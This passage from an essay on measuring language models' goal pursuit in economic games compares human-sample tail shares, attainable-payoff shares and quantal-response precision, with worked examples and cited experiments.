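Human data are still useful, and in some ways better than the alternatives. Large data sets on people's choices in these games already exist, and anyone with access to one can check a score. The data record what people did, so nobody has to guess what an unoptimized choice would look like. A tail share also requires only a ranking of the options, not an assumption about how much better one is than the next.

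The comparison also shows in which direction a model differs from people and whether the difference changes over time. Affonso, for example, found a sharp fall in cooperation in OpenAI's small models. Their developers and users would probably want to know about it, even if nobody could say whether the models' goal had changed or they had become better at pursuing it.

The human distribution would work best as a measure of optimization in a task with many possible results and few people near the top. One example is a negotiation over several issues in which both people and models are told to earn as many points as they can. If 88,595 people played, as many as in the MobLab data, and 89 of them did at least as well as the model, the tail share would be about one in 1,000. The model would then score about 10 bits, with a sampling error of only about 0.15 bits.

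Such a task would fix the ordering of outcomes in advance and leave plenty of room above typical human scores. It would still need several negotiations per person and a check that rewording the instructions doesn't change the result. A high score would show only that the model got further toward the goal than nearly all the human participants, and it might have done so with very little effort.

### The share of the attainable payoff

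Researchers can also measure a player's choices without a human sample, by calculating the best and worst results that the rules allow and expressing the player's result as a share of that range. A dictator who gives half scores 50% on their own payoff, 50% on the partner's payoff and 100% on equality. These scores are the same whether the comparison group is in Los Angeles or the Amazon.

Abels and colleagues used this scale in three games with scripted partners. They calculated it separately for a model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and a fictional environmental outcome. In the last round of a public goods game, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B scored high on their own payoff and low on their partner's. Researchers who report all four values don't have to pick one goal in advance, but the values don't show which of the results the model was optimizing for.

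The share can also make poor play look good. In the bomb risk game, a player who picks a number of boxes from 0 to 100 at random averages 66% of the highest expected winnings, while GPT-4o's average choice of 14 boxes earns 48%. The scale therefore needs a random player's score as its zero point.

The measure also doesn't account for difficulty. Keeping all the money in the dictator game earns 100% of the attainable payoff, as would perfect play in a negotiation that almost nobody can solve. Human tail shares differ between these two cases, so it makes sense to report them alongside the measure.

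### Precision in quantal response

Another alternative measures how reliably a player chooses what it prefers. Quantal response models assume that the probability of choosing option k is

P(k) ∝ exp(λU(k)),

where U(k) is the option's utility and λ is the player's precision. If λ is zero, the player picks at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the best option more and more often. The logit estimates of the payoff weight b used the same formula with λ fixed at 1.

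Take two dictators who both care only about equality and can give $30, $40 or $50 out of $100. Their utility is minus the gap between the two payoffs, so the options are worth −40, −20 and 0:

| | Gives $30 | Gives $40 | Gives $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.02 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| λ = 0.2 | less than 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

Both players have the same goal and the same most common choice, and a $50 gift gets the same score in bits from either of them. The difference between them appears only over many games. One gift of $50 is about twice as likely from the more precise player, and ten in a row are about 1,500 times as likely. Repeated answers therefore help estimate λ, even though they are not separate achievements.

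Choices alone can't separate λ from the scale of U, as the rescaled payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma showed. Abels and colleagues solved this by requiring the weights on payoffs, equality and the environment to add up to 1, and by dividing all outcomes by the ten tokens that players received each round. They presented each model with 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of these ten times. Comparing choices across scenarios helps to show what a model values, and the repetitions show how much its choices vary within the same scenario.

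An accurate estimate of λ also requires assuming the right goal. All three models that Abels and colleagues tested seemed to value their partner's payoff about as much as their own in simple one-shot tasks, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. If researchers took the goal from the simple tasks and estimated λ from the games, a model that consistently pursued its own payoff would look like one that pursued a shared goal carelessly. Estimating goals and precision together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models perfectly pursued the goals in their instructions. However, Abels and colleagues caution that even joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate goals from precision.

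There may also be no stable utility function to estimate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and how much they would want for swapping one item for another. No single utility function could reproduce the answers well. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so a model's own choices in a game might be more coherent, but if they are not, λ has no clear meaning.

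A high λ can also come from a habit, such as GPT-4o's tendency to pick the number 42, which would look like a very precise preference unless researchers changed the options. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, so λ describes a model together with its settings.

*Individual Preferences for Giving* (2005) collected enough choices from each person, at different prices, to estimate that person's preferences, which ranged from perfectly selfish to utilitarian. With such data, one could estimate λ for each person and count how many people pursue their own goals at least as consistently as a model pursues its goal. Selfish and generous players could then be compared on the same scale. But the task would have to be fairly hard. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 158 of 176 students never contradicted themselves, so a perfectly consistent model would score less than 0.2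 bits.
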